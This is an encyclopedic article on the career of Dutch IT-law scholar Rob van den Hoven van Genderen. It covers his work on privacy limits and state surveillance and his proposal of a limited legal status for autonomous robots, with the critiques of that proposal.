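# Robert van den Hoven van Genderen: career and work in information technology law

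## Who is Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, and what posts has he held?

Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, usually called Rob, is a Dutch legal scholar who works on information technology (IT) law. He moved to academia from the telecommunications industry, directed the Centre for Law and Internet at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) until 2022, and has worked with a research team at the University of Lapland in Finland since 2019. He is probably best known for his part in the debate over whether robots should have their own legal status, and in the older debate over how far a state may go in accessing private data in the name of security.

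IT law governs computers, networks and data, including telecommunications, privacy and online crime. One part of it, data protection law, sets out how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Both humans and companies have it, so a company can own a building or be sued.

### The biographies and the posts

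Most of the public information about his career comes from short biographies of the kind that speakers and authors usually supply themselves. The University of Lapland's *Speakers*, published for a Nordic law and technology conference in 2023, deserves the most trust because he worked at the university. It is also the only one with a date. The fullest is *Professor Rob van den Hoven van Genderen*, from the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit that has him on its advisory board. *Robert van den Hoven van Genderen*, from the Swiss legal publisher Weblaw, and *Rob van den Hoven van Genderen*, from the robotics news site Robohub, match almost word for word, down to the misprint "Council of Europe sand Nato". They clearly go back to one text, so their agreement proves little. *Hoven van Genderen, Robert van den*, from PONT Data&Privacy, a Dutch site for privacy professionals, is shorter.

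The table lists his posts in their most likely order. The order of the first two is a guess based on Weblaw and the Lifeboat Foundation, which seem to list his most recent jobs first.

| Post | Dates | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary for information policy, Netherlands employers' organisation | Unknown | Lifeboat Foundation, Weblaw |
| Director of regulatory affairs, BT Netherlands and Telfort | Unknown; Telfort was a new company in 1997 | Lifeboat Foundation, Weblaw |
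| Executive legal officer, EU project HEMOLIA | Unknown; the project ran from 2011 to 2014 | Lifeboat Foundation, Weblaw |
| Associate professor, VU | Unknown | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Director, Centre for Law and Internet, VU | Start unknown; until 2022 | University of Lapland |
| Lawyer or partner, Switchlegal, Amsterdam | Unknown | Lifeboat Foundation, Weblaw, PONT Data&Privacy |
| Researcher, University of Lapland | From 2019 | University of Lapland |
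| President, Dutch Association for AI and Robot Law | Unknown; in office at some point after he joined Lapland | PONT Data&Privacy |

### Education

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Van den Hoven van Genderen earned a doctorate in privacy law with a dissertation called *Privacy Limitation Clauses, Trojan Horses under the Disguise of Democracy*. Weblaw gives his title as "Dr. iur." (doctor of law), which is consistent with this. None of the biographies gives the university that awarded the doctorate, the year, the supervisor, or the place or subject of his first degrees. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists an MSc after his name, which may point to a first degree in something other than law, since Dutch law graduates normally use the title "mr." or LLM.

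It is a fair guess, but only a guess, that van den Hoven van Genderen received his doctorate in or shortly before 2016. That year the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer published his *Privacy Limitation Clauses* (2016), a 330-page book with the same title and subtitle as the dissertation, and Dutch scholars often publish a thesis as a book at about the time they defend it. If the guess is right, he took the degree well into his working life, after his years in telecoms and after HEMOLIA.

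### The employers' organisation, BT and Telfort

His earliest known post was secretary for information policy at what his biographers call the Netherlands Employers Organisation. This is presumably VNO-NCW, the largest Dutch employers' federation, or one of the bodies that merged to form it. A secretary in such a federation is a policy officer who works out what employers want from the government on a subject and lobbies for it.

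From there he seems to have moved to the telephone business, as director of regulatory affairs at BT Netherlands and Telfort. The University of Lapland's biography shortens this to "British Telecoms", which could be mistaken for the London parent company, but the other biographies name the Dutch firms. A director of regulatory affairs deals with ministries and regulators for a company, comments on draft laws, files complaints against competitors, answers theirs, and tells the board what the rules allow.

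That was a central job at Telfort, because the company's business depended on rules that officials were still writing. The Netherlands opened its market for fixed-line telephony on 1 July 1997, half a year before the European Union's deadline. Computable, a Dutch IT trade paper, reported that month that PTT Telecom, the former state monopoly, served 8.6 million telephone numbers and had a turnover of more than 15 billion guilders, while Telfort, a joint venture of BT and the Dutch Railways, expected a few hundred million for the time being. BT, once the monopolist in its own country, was now trying to enter Europe's open markets through alliances with local companies, as Computable noted in another article.

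The early opening of the telephone market had left a gap in the law, which the government explained in the memorandum to a repair bill, *Wijziging van de Wet op de telecommunicatievoorzieningen* (1997), from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Ministers had planned to open the market as part of a complete new telecommunications act, but parliament brought the date forward by an amendment. The amended law let new companies offer telephone calls without requiring PTT Telecom to connect its network to theirs. Telfort's customers might therefore have been unable to call anyone on PTT Telecom's network, which nearly everyone still used. The repair bill required PTT Telecom to connect any rival with its own customers, on equal terms and at prices based on cost.

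The next dispute was over what counted as cost. According to Computable, the ministry made PTT Telecom lower its charge for incoming traffic from 4 to 3.6 cents a minute, but left the 7.1-cent charge for outgoing traffic unchanged for the time being. The second charge mattered more to the newcomers because it applied when a PTT subscriber chose Telfort for a long-distance call. The subscriber had to dial 1616 before the area code every time, or PTT Telecom would carry the call. Customers who wanted to switch companies and keep their number had to wait until 1 January 1999. Telfort's general director complained that Britain had arranged this in seven months. The director also praised Oftel, the British regulator, for being tough on BT, a co-owner of Telfort, and hoped that OPTA, the new Dutch regulator, would be as tough on PTT Telecom.

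A few years later, Telfort's mobile company and KPN Mobile, part of the former monopolist's group, were in a dispute over Telfort's own prices for delivering calls from KPN's network. In a provisional decision in December 2001, OPTA (2001) held that it had the power to set rules for those prices.

No document shows which of these disputes, if any, van den Hoven van Genderen handled himself. The disputes do show what the work involved, and it was thorough training in IT law from the perspective of a company that needed the regulator's help.

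### Amsterdam: the university and the law firm

At VU he became director of the Centre for Law and Internet in the law faculty. The University of Lapland's biography calls it the "Institute for Internet Law", and PONT Data&Privacy's adds intellectual property to the name, but these appear to be the same post. His start date is unknown. The Lifeboat Foundation also credits him with starting VU's first course on robot law.

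He also worked for Switchlegal, an Amsterdam law firm, while at the university. Weblaw lists him as the firm's managing partner, PONT Data&Privacy as a consulting partner, and the Lifeboat Foundation as an adviser and associate. A managing partner runs the firm, while a consulting partner or an associate may only take on some of its cases. He may have held all of these positions in turn, but the biographies don't include dates, so the order is unclear.

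### HEMOLIA

One of his side roles was "executive legal officer" in HEMOLIA, a European research project on money laundering. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database (*Hybrid Enhanced Money Laundering Intelligence, Investigation, Incrimination and Alerts*), the project ran from 1 May 2011 to 30 April 2014 and cost about €4.4 million, of which the EU paid just under €3 million. The Israeli company Verint Systems coordinated it.

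HEMOLIA was meant to add telephone and internet data to the bank data that investigators already used. In the process described in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, a bank uses ordinary software to flag suspicious transactions and reports each flag to the national financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports. If the unit decides to investigate a suspect, HEMOLIA's tools search bank and telephone company data for everyone linked to the case. The tools produce an alert, which gives a customer a risk level, and a map of the suspected network, which combines bank and telephone data. Only the intelligence unit or the police can call up the map.

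The project needed a lawyer because bank secrecy, telecommunications law and data protection all restrict who may see such records. CORDIS described legal research as "a major part" of the project. The legal team surveyed the international, European and national rules, defined the roles of banks, intelligence units and police, and wrote guidelines for the investigators and for the system.

The partners' descriptions vary on the sensitive question of how much an alert may reveal. In the original objectives, they promised to send alerts to banks and intelligence units "without disclosing any private data". In the later CORDIS final summary, intelligence units and police could receive a fuller version with some customer information, but banks could not. *The ‘HEMOLIA’ Project*, from the Polish research institute Łukasiewicz-PIAP, describes "partially anonymised information" going to law enforcement.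 Van den Hoven van Genderen later included anti-money-laundering law in his 2016 book as one of four areas in which states limit privacy.

His own share in the legal work is harder to establish. The final summary doesn't credit the results to anyone, so the evidence that he was executive legal officer comes from his biographies. Two details offer some indirect support. The second of the project's three workshops took place in Amsterdam on 18 June 2012, and two of the twelve participant addresses listed on CORDIS have the postcode of the VU campus.

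### Advisory roles, visiting posts and associations

According to his biographies, he has also advised the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, and NATO on privacy. A paper on cybercrime investigation and personal data that he prepared for the Council of Europe supports the first claim. Only the biographies support the second, and the Lifeboat Foundation's version specifies the "NATO Scientific Council". The Lifeboat Foundation is also the only one to add the United Nations. None of the biographies dates this advice or describes its outcome, and it could have been anything from a long appointment to a single report.

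His visiting posts were in East Asia. The University of Lapland lists him as a visiting professor at Kyushu University in Japan, Taiwan University and Peking University. PONT Data&Privacy also lists the first two. Weblaw lists him as a fellow at Peking, a looser tie than a visiting professorship, and adds a fellowship with a robot-law group at Tohoku University in Japan. The sources give no dates for these posts.

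He was president of the Dutch Association for AI and Robot Law (NVAIR in Dutch), according to PONT Data&Privacy. The association studies the legal and social consequences of AI and robotics. Computable reported that seven months after its founding it had about thirty members (twenty lawyers, five students and five others, some of them IT specialists) and was preparing its first members' meeting. PONT Data&Privacy also lists him as a member of the editorial board of a journal it calls "Computer Law", probably a literal translation of *Computerrecht*, the Dutch journal in the field.

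### Lapland, and the question of his rank

Since 2019 he has worked with Rosa Ballardini, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Lapland, on the HIPE team. HIPE is a Finnish project on emotional AI, which detects, infers or responds to human emotions. He and Ballardini organised an international conference on the subject, which is listed in the University of Lapland's *Ethical and Legal Aspects on Human-Technology Interoperability*.

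He is an emeritus professor, according to Lapland's 2023 conference biography, which gives 2022 as the end of his Amsterdam directorship. PONT Data&Privacy still lists him as director, probably because its text was written before he stepped down. That text mentions his work at Lapland, so it dates from 2019 or later. Lapland's date is therefore the better one for the end of the directorship. He has continued to publish since retiring, including a co-written piece on emotional AI in the workplace in *HIPE Project Policy Brief* (Schütte, van den Hoven van Genderen and colleagues, 2024).

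Sources disagree about his academic rank. The Lifeboat Foundation uses "Professor" in its page heading but describes him in the text as an associate professor at VU. Robohub calls him "Professor Dr.", while Weblaw uses only "Dr." in a nearly identical text. PONT Data&Privacy describes him as a professor of AI and robot law at Lapland, but the University of Lapland, in a news item about a conference in June 2023, referred to "Professor Rosa Ballardini and University Researcher Rob van den Hoven van Genderen". In Finland, a university researcher holds a senior research post below that of professor.

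Translation may explain part of the inconsistency in his titles, since English speakers routinely call an associate professor "professor", whereas the Dutch reserve the title for full professors. His visiting professorships in Asia could also explain it. The most specific descriptions are associate professor in Amsterdam and university researcher in Lapland, and the second comes from his employer. But Lapland also calls him an "emeritus professor", without naming the university where he held the chair.

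## What did he argue about privacy and state surveillance?

Before he turned to robots, van den Hoven van Genderen spent years studying when a state may set privacy aside to fight crime or protect security. He argued that it sometimes may, but only if the law makes clear in advance which offences, people and data are involved. He thought European law demanded much less, because its exceptions to the right to privacy were so vague.

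Those exceptions sit in what he calls privacy limitation clauses, provisions that let a state restrict the right on stated grounds. The best known is in the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8(1) gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 8(2) then allows a public authority to interfere if it passes three tests:

- The interference must be in accordance with the law.
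- It must serve a listed interest: national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, health or morals, or the rights of others.
- It must be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that it answers a pressing social need and goes no further than its aim justifies (proportionality).

Almost anything a police force wants to do will serve some interest on that list, so the second test rarely stops a government, and the other two tests are mainly what limit it.

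### The 2008 paper for the Council of Europe

Van den Hoven van Genderen (2008) prepared the discussion paper *Cybercrime investigation and the protection of personal data and privacy* for the Council of Europe to help countries apply the Convention on Cybercrime without breaching privacy. The Council noted that the paper, dated 25 March 2008, did not necessarily reflect official positions.

The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, obliges countries to let their investigators have stored computer data preserved for up to 90 days, collect traffic data (who contacted whom, and when) in real time, and intercept the content of messages. Each country's own law largely determines the safeguards.

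His main complaint about the treaty was that it made the powers uniform but let the protection vary by country. He wrote that the articles on real-time collection and interception set no limits at all on the use of these measures. This overstates the case, because the treaty reserves interception of content for serious offences, and another article, which he cites himself, ties the powers to specific criminal investigations. But each country decides which offences count as serious, so his practical point still holds. He also conceded that it was hardly possible to harmonise criminal procedure across so many states.

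He found the same looseness in the United Nations' 1990 guidelines on computer files, whose exceptions he thought too general for an independent authority to enforce. He contrasted them with the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, also from 1990, which grants a right to privacy "without reservations", though he added that this guaranteed nothing in practice. The comparison doesn't really work, because Article 24 of the declaration makes all its rights subject to sharia, an extremely broad limitation.

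### The case for wider powers, and his answer

Van den Hoven van Genderen reports that the argument for giving investigators more power starts with criminals' use of computers. Dutch police said criminals had more ways to communicate and ran their own electronic surveillance, while the evidence was in huge, volatile files spread across the world. A single attack can do damage in many countries at once, and new kinds of offence are hard to define before someone commits them.

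A Dutch interior minister told parliament in 2003–04 that, to catch terrorists while they were still preparing, the authorities would have to search large databases of people who were not suspects. In November 2007 the justice minister, Ernst Hirsch Ballin, said that the European Convention protects security and privacy equally and makes neither absolute.

Van den Hoven van Genderen accepted that new crimes might well call for new powers, and that some international crime needs more surveillance than other offences do. But he called complexity "the ultimate reason to be even more prudent", rather than a reason to relax the rules on personal data.

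He also wanted figures to support the case for storing data. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telecoms companies, like those he had once worked for, store traffic data on all their customers for six months to two years. The Dutch justice minister defended 18 months as useful for complex investigations and cold cases, but could not say when asked how many cases had gone unsolved for lack of data.

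His last argument was that the police could respect data protection principles "without hampering the work" of the authorities. This is the weakest part of his answer, because he gives no evidence for it and some of the principles would clearly hamper that work. For example, a suspect who learns of a search can destroy evidence. He allows exceptions for such cases, but then he faces his original problem of how to word an exception so that it stays narrow.

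### Criminal law as prevention law

The paper warns most strongly about police acting before there is a crime or a suspect. Under the Dutch code of criminal procedure, officers normally need a reasonable suspicion that a particular person has committed an offence. Van den Hoven van Genderen noted that Dutch police could now act without one for terrorist offences. Police forces were also storing "soft data", vague indications that someone might be involved in serious crime, sometimes from an anonymous source. With data mining, software that looks for patterns in large databases, they could use this material to build profiles and predict who might offend.

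He argued that if the police don't have to specify either the suspect or the act, criminal law turns into "a kind of prevention law" that would be hard to tell apart from the law of a dictatorship. Here he drew on the German criminal lawyer Ulrich Sieber, who described criminal law as losing its boundaries and merging with a new law of security.

He had some evidence that such powers spread. The FBI had started mining data to find potential terrorists, and had gone on to look for identity theft, housing fraud, fraud by internet pharmacies, and false claims on car and health insurance. He also quoted a more favourable example from Virginia, where police compared crime reports with weather, traffic and paydays. They found that robberies rose on paydays near shops that cashed cheques, so they could send officers there in advance. He replied that police work requires more scruples than weather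 forecasting. That is true, but it overlooks why the Virginia project was less intrusive. As he describes it, the police were predicting where and when robberies would happen rather than who would commit them.

The comparison with dictatorship goes too far, as one of his own examples suggests, because a dictatorship would not have had a court that restrained its intelligence service in this way. On 27 February 2008, four weeks before the date of the paper, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia secretly search people's computers over the internet. The court recognised a new basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. It allowed secret searches only where facts pointed to a concrete threat to life, limb, liberty or the foundations of the state, and in principle only with a judge's order.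 The authorities could act before the danger was near if specific facts pointed to specific people. The court therefore accepted preventive searches but required specific grounds for them, which is close to what he wanted.

### The eight principles

The paper ends with a list of principles for police and judicial authorities. A footnote attributes the list to his own study and to a proposal made in Larnaca, Cyprus, in May 2007 by Europe's data protection authorities, the regulators who enforce privacy law. The footnote doesn't show which principles came from which source. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from the wording and from a list of standard data protection principles earlier in the paper.

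| Principle | What it requires of the police | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fair collection | Gather data by fair and lawful means | Existing treaties and guidelines |
| Proportionality | Gather no more than the purpose requires | Existing treaties and guidelines |
| Clear description | Before processing someone's data, establish that person's link to an offence the criminal code clearly describes | His own |
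| Purpose specification | Name a lawful purpose and keep to it, with no catch-all clause for other uses | Existing treaties; the ban on catch-all clauses probably from the authorities |
| Informing the person | Say who controls the data, who may receive it and on what legal basis | Probably the authorities |
| Sensitive data | Don't process data on matters such as race, beliefs or health unless national law sets special conditions | Existing treaties, probably by way of the authorities |
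| Categories of people | Treat suspects differently from everyone else | Probably the authorities |
| Accountability | Record every search, all storage and any outside party, and answer for breaches | Existing guidelines; the duty to record perhaps his own |

He credits the authorities with also demanding common standards for sending data to countries outside Europe, a right for people to see their own data, and, where appropriate, a check by the regulator before processing begins.

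If a country would not put the principles into law, he recommended that it put them into codes of conduct instead. This is an odd fallback, since a few pages earlier he had dismissed such codes as too general to influence what the police do.

### Searching the records of people who are not suspects

The interior minister's plan is a good test of the list. Suppose the police want a year of call records for everyone in a city, though almost nobody there is a suspect. Software would search the records for people whose calls follow the same pattern as those of a known terrorist cell.

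Fair collection means that the police need a legal power to demand the records. Proportionality may limit the request, perhaps to one month of records, with numbers but no names until the software finds a match. The telephone company kept the records for billing, so purpose specification requires a law that permits the new use. It also means that an officer who finds signs of tax fraud by chance can't simply pass them to the tax office. Calls to a clinic, a mosque or a trade union can reveal sensitive data about a person's health, religion or union membership, and for that reason alone the search would need special conditions in law.

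The plan does not meet the principle of clear description, which requires the police to connect a person with an offence before they process that person's data. Here they process the data to find out whom to connect. Taken literally, the principle bans the search altogether. Yet van den Hoven van Genderen also calls data mining an important instrument against crime and terrorism, if the police use it with "the utmost prudence". There would also be little need to distinguish between categories of people if the police could process only suspects' data.

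One way to reconcile these statements is to divide the search into stages, giving the police narrow powers for the first pass and fuller ones only once a pattern raises reasonable suspicion about a particular person. He hints at this when he asks for separate rules for the stage before an investigation, the investigation itself and the criminal proceedings. But he never says what the police may do in the first stage, which is the stage the minister was asking about.

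The remaining principles apply mostly after the search. He admits that the police will hardly ever inform people during an investigation, and suggests reports that those people can see later, if circumstances allow. Accountability requires a record of the search, so that a regulator or a court can check it. For a search of a whole city, this may be the most useful protection on the list, since few of the people affected would know they had something to complain about.

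### From the paper to the book

The next year, Van den Hoven van Genderen (2009) put the question to a wider audience in *Trading Privacy for Security*. He asked whether the authorities need our personal data to protect national security and fight computer crime, whether they use it only for legitimate purposes, and whether they keep it safe. He also asked "do we really care?", a question missing from the paper for governments.

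The idea of trading privacy for security has critics. Using the same kind of three-part test as Article 8(2), Hildebrandt (2013) concluded in *Balance or trade-off* that a government that trades some privacy for security must compensate with effective safeguards. Van den Hoven van Genderen's 2008 list, which includes records, access rights and outside checks, fits that view better than the title of his article does.

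The longest work in the series is *Privacy Limitation Clauses*, a book published on 21 December 2016 that shares its title with his dissertation. In it, van den Hoven van Genderen examines four areas of law: data protection, the interception and retention of telecoms data, anti-money-laundering rules, and national security measures against terrorism. He had worked in telecoms and on a money-laundering project, so he knew at least two of these from practice.

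The table of contents gives a fair idea of the argument. A history of the right to privacy is followed by a chapter called "Limiting Human Rights: From Exceptional Circumstances to General Conditions", which suggests that exceptions meant for emergencies have become routine. He then turns to the European Court of Human Rights' case law on Article 8(2), and after that to telecoms, terrorism and money laundering. The subtitle, *Trojan Horses under the Disguise of Democracy*, presumably plays on the phrase "necessary in a democratic society" and means that a clause that looks like a protection allows intrusion. If so, he had become more suspicious since 2008, when he concluded his paper by saying that any choice between privacy and other values must at least be democratic.

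According to the publisher's promotional description, the book's main contribution is a set of circumstances in which a state should be allowed to limit privacy, together with the principles behind them. The description doesn't list them. An annex reprints the Siracusa Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in Sicily in 1984 for the limitation clauses in the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. Under these principles, the state must justify any limit, read the clause strictly and in favour of the right, and choose the least restrictive means that will work. Since the book reprints these principles, his own conditions probably build on them, and probably also on the Strasbourg case law.

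### How EU law has changed

EU law has since moved closer to his position on data retention. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige*, decided on the day his book came out, the court held that member states may not order general retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. The court later allowed exceptions, and since *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body.

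The main law on police data is now Directive 2016/680, which member states had to apply from May 2018. It contains much of what he and the data protection authorities had asked for. Police must distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and others, keep logs of what they do in automated systems, and process sensitive data only when strictly necessary. The directive has no equivalent of his clear description principle, and it expressly covers data processing to prevent crime. It also does not apply to national security, where he had described control over the intelligence agencies as "almost not existent".

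## How did he turn to robot law, and what legal status did he propose for robots?

Van den Hoven van Genderen was publishing on robots by the end of 2014, while he was still working on privacy. By early 2017 he had reached his main proposal, that some autonomous robots may need a limited legal status so that they can perform legal acts. A legal act is one meant to change someone's legal position, such as making a contract. The status would depend on what society needs the robot to do, and he did not think it should carry the same rights as a human's.

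### From privacy to robots

The earliest trace of Van den Hoven van Genderen's interest in robot law is an article he wrote with E. van Duin for the Dutch newspaper NRC, published on 20 December 2014. Its title ends "and deserves its own rights", and he cites it in his main paper on the subject, *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?* (2017). In 2015 he contributed a chapter to a book on medical machines, *Machine medical ethics and robot law: legal necessity or science fiction?*, which discusses who is responsible for a drone that flies itself, or for a surgical laser that cuts in the wrong place because of an internet fault outside the surgeon's control.

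He continued to work on privacy after turning to robots. His long book on privacy limits came out two years after the NRC article, and the Lifeboat Foundation lists two works that cover both subjects, *Robo Sapiens and data protection* and *Privacy and Data Protection in the Age of Pervasive Technologies*. The foundation gives no date for the robot-law course he started at VU, so it is unclear whether the teaching or the writing came first. According to the notes for Unlimited Robotics' podcast *Law and Ethics of Robotics with Rob van den Hoven van Genderen*, he taught the subject in Amsterdam, at Kyushu and in Lapland.

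He gives no reason for his change of subject in his 2017 writing, and his biographers don't offer one either.

Most of his work on robots and personhood appeared between 2017 and 2019. On 8 February 2017 he discussed the legal status of robots on Dutch radio, in BNR's *Rechten en plichten voor robots en techplannen van VVD* (2017). The main paper followed on 23 February, and Robohub published *Artificial people* (2017), a short article for general readers, on 31 March. He then wrote three longer chapters: *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?* (2018), one on the same theme in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, and *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* (2019). The 2019 chapter appeared in a book on medical imaging and draws on his earlier articles and talks.

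### Why a robot might need a legal status

The argument in the February 2017 paper starts from what robots will do. A search robot could meet a seller's bot, exchange codes with it and reserve a seat, making an agreement that no human confirmed. This problem arises with robots that take part in society, such as those in care, security or medicine, but not with factory robots, which follow instructions in a fixed process.

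Under civil law, a robot is an object, so it can't be a party to a contract or owe anyone money. He saw no need to change this as long as someone could trace the robot's act to a responsible person, but he thought tracing would get harder as systems became more autonomous and interacted more with each other. His example was the self-driving car. Traffic law makes the driver responsible, but the driver no longer controls the car, which depends on its manufacturer, the road authority, the weather service and whoever designed its algorithm. Carmakers were accepting liability for the time being, but he expected them to stop because of the cost.

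He then asked what existing legal persons have in common. For humans he considered the soul, free will and intelligence, and found none of them decisive. He called the argument from free will "certainly not watertight", and he thought nearly every robot would soon pass the Turing test of intelligence, in which a machine must convince a questioner that it is human. Companies have legal personality without any of these qualities. The Dutch East India Company had it from 1602 because trade required it, and the ancient Egyptians used foundations to maintain their temples. In the 2018 chapter he added states to the comparison. He concluded that the law grants legal personality for a purpose and fits the powers to that purpose.

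Personhood also comes in degrees. A child is a legal person but acts under supervision. Until the law changed in 1956, a married Dutch woman needed her husband's permission to perform legal acts. A Roman slave could conclude transactions and testify in court while belonging to a master. These comparisons are uncomfortable, but they support his point that the law has long recognized statuses between a thing and a full person.

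He concluded that certain robots could have a legal status of their own (*sui generis*), with as much legal personality as their work requires. As a safeguard, he suggested a guardian or receiver who could take control of a robot that went wrong, much as a court can appoint a guardian for someone who has lost mental capacity.

He also expressed the test for legal personality as a formula, R = ai.mn > hi = rp. He explains that a need for legal personality (rp) arises if a robot's autonomous intelligence (ai) multiplied by the social demand for it (mn, presumably *maatschappelijke noodzaak*, Dutch for social necessity) exceeds human intelligence (hi). The formula can't be used to calculate a result, because he gives no units for either factor. Taken literally, it would also let a machine with little intelligence qualify if enough people wanted it.

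The argument is weakest where it moves from robots making contracts to robots needing a legal status. He agreed with Voulon, whose 2010 dissertation dealt with automated contracts, that any legal effect a system causes is attributed to the person or company that decided to use it. Under that rule, a robot can order groceries without being a legal person. It would need its own status only if nobody had decided to use it, or if it would be unfair to hold the person who did to the result. He expected such cases, but about the closest he comes to describing one is the self-driving car, which somebody still chose to put on the road.

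### Asimov's laws and certification

In the Robohub article he discussed science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties. He called the laws "good thoughts, but motivated by fear and the desire for human control", and worried that they would slow down AI.

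Six weeks earlier, the European Parliament had said in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) that nobody can convert Asimov's laws into machine code, so it treated them as rules for the designers, producers and operators of robots.

He preferred Murphy and Woods's alternative to Asimov's laws. Under their laws, humans may deploy a robot only if the people and the machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles. It must also have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. Requiring this handover is also a form of human control, so their laws keep some of what he disliked in Asimov's.

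He added his own conditions to these. A robot must benefit society through its task, and society must accept an autonomous intelligent robot as "an equal partner in performing legal acts". To perform such acts, the robot needs a certificate showing that it reaches the level of the Turing test, has a socially acceptable intelligence that adapts to circumstances, and understands legal and moral norms. If he was right that nearly every robot would soon pass the Turing test, the main obstacle is understanding norms, and he does not explain how an examiner would test for that.

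He wanted an international committee of lawyers, philosophers, ethicists, computer scientists, political scientists and economists to work on the question, and he warned that robots might otherwise eventually find a solution themselves.

The phrase "equal partner" is a noticeable change from his position five weeks earlier. In February he thought legal personality was conceivable for certain robots, but only if it was socially and legally necessary. In March he wrote that a social robot could not make arrangements with doctors and suppliers without some acceptance of its legal personality, which is hard to reconcile with the rule he had taken from Voulon. The change may just reflect the bolder style of a popular article.

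By the 2019 chapter he was also asking whether AI could become sentient or would always resemble the person in the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. In both later chapters he wrote that resistance to robot personhood comes partly from people's fear of losing control and their belief in their own superiority.

### A care robot orders the wrong supplies

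One of his examples in the February paper is a care robot that a social service sends to someone who needs help at home. The robot runs the household and orders what the client needs. Suppose the service lets it spend €200 a month, and the robot orders €2,000 worth of the wrong wound dressings from a pharmacy that won't take them back.

Legal theorist Visa Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, describes three common ways to treat an AI that does business: as a tool, as a representative (in law, an agent) or as a legal person. They give different results when applied to the dressings.

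| The robot is | Whom the order binds | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The social service, as if its own staff had placed the order | The service, which may be able to sue the programmer or manufacturer |
| An agent | Possibly nobody, because the robot exceeded its authority; the service, if the pharmacy had good reason to trust the robot | The pharmacy if nobody is bound, otherwise the service |
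| A legal person | The robot | The robot, until its money runs out, and then the pharmacy, unless there is insurance |

If a human agent overstepped the limit, the pharmacy could often claim the money from the agent. It can't claim money from a robot unless the robot can own property. If the robot is a legal person with €500 in its account, the pharmacy loses €1,500. A guardian with the power to cancel the robot's contracts could make things worse for the pharmacy by undoing the sale after delivery.

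So each step away from treating the robot as a tool tends to move risk from the service, which chose to use the robot, to the pharmacy, which didn't. A careful pharmacy would respond by asking the service to guarantee the robot's orders, and the service would then be paying again, as it would if the robot were a tool.

### The European Parliament's electronic person

Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017, a week before his main paper appeared. He had worked from the drafts and cited the report by Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led Parliament's work on the resolution. Paragraph 59(f) asked the European Commission to study a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution did not oblige the Commission to propose this. RENFORCE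 Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) points out that Parliament also held that, for now, a human, not a robot, must be responsible.

Parliament and van den Hoven van Genderen both started from the premise that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool. Parliament was mainly concerned with compensation for damage, though it also mentioned machines that choose their business partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. His case centred on those contracts and other legal acts.

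Parliament suggested a register of advanced robots, whereas he suggested certificates. It insisted that humans keep control of intelligent machines at all times, which he regarded with some suspicion. He also objected to its definition of a smart robot because it excluded biological life, which he didn't want to rule out in advance. There is no sign that his work influenced the resolution.

### The objections

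In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed it, and the number reached 257 by June. The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", and thought science fiction had distorted Parliament's picture of robots.

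They argue against basing robots' legal status on existing models. A robot with a status modelled on that of humans would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights law. A status modelled on that of companies wouldn't work either, because a company needs human beings to represent and direct it, according to the letter as quoted in UP' Magazine.

According to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the consequences. Van den Hoven van Genderen quotes the letter's passage on human rights in a note to his 2019 chapter. His February 2017 paper had already offered a reply of sorts, that an artificial person would not have the same rights as a human. The guardian he proposed would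 also put a human behind the robot. The argument from existing models therefore does little to undermine a status designed from scratch, which is what he and Parliament were considering.

A lawyer who signed the letter gave a more damaging reason on the RENFORCE Blog, which is that it is hard to say what makes a robot autonomous. Even the Game of Life, a computer simulation with a few simple rules, could count as "taking decisions". For now, people can also still trace the human part in what robots do. Van den Hoven van Genderen made legal status depend on the degree of autonomy, but his formula doesn't provide a way to measure it.

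Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, whose 2017 article is among the references in his 2019 chapter, objected that nobody could hold an electronic person to its duties. They agreed with him that the law can make almost anything a person and can grant rights and duties separately. But they worried that people would use robots as a shield against liability, and they pointed to the International Tin Council. Several states used this organisation to try to corner the tin market, and it ran up debts and became insolvent when the price collapsed. The creditors got nothing from the states in the English courts, because their contracts were with the Council. A robot could be worse, since there may be no human directing it for a court to reach, and imprisoning a bankrupt robot would serve no purpose.

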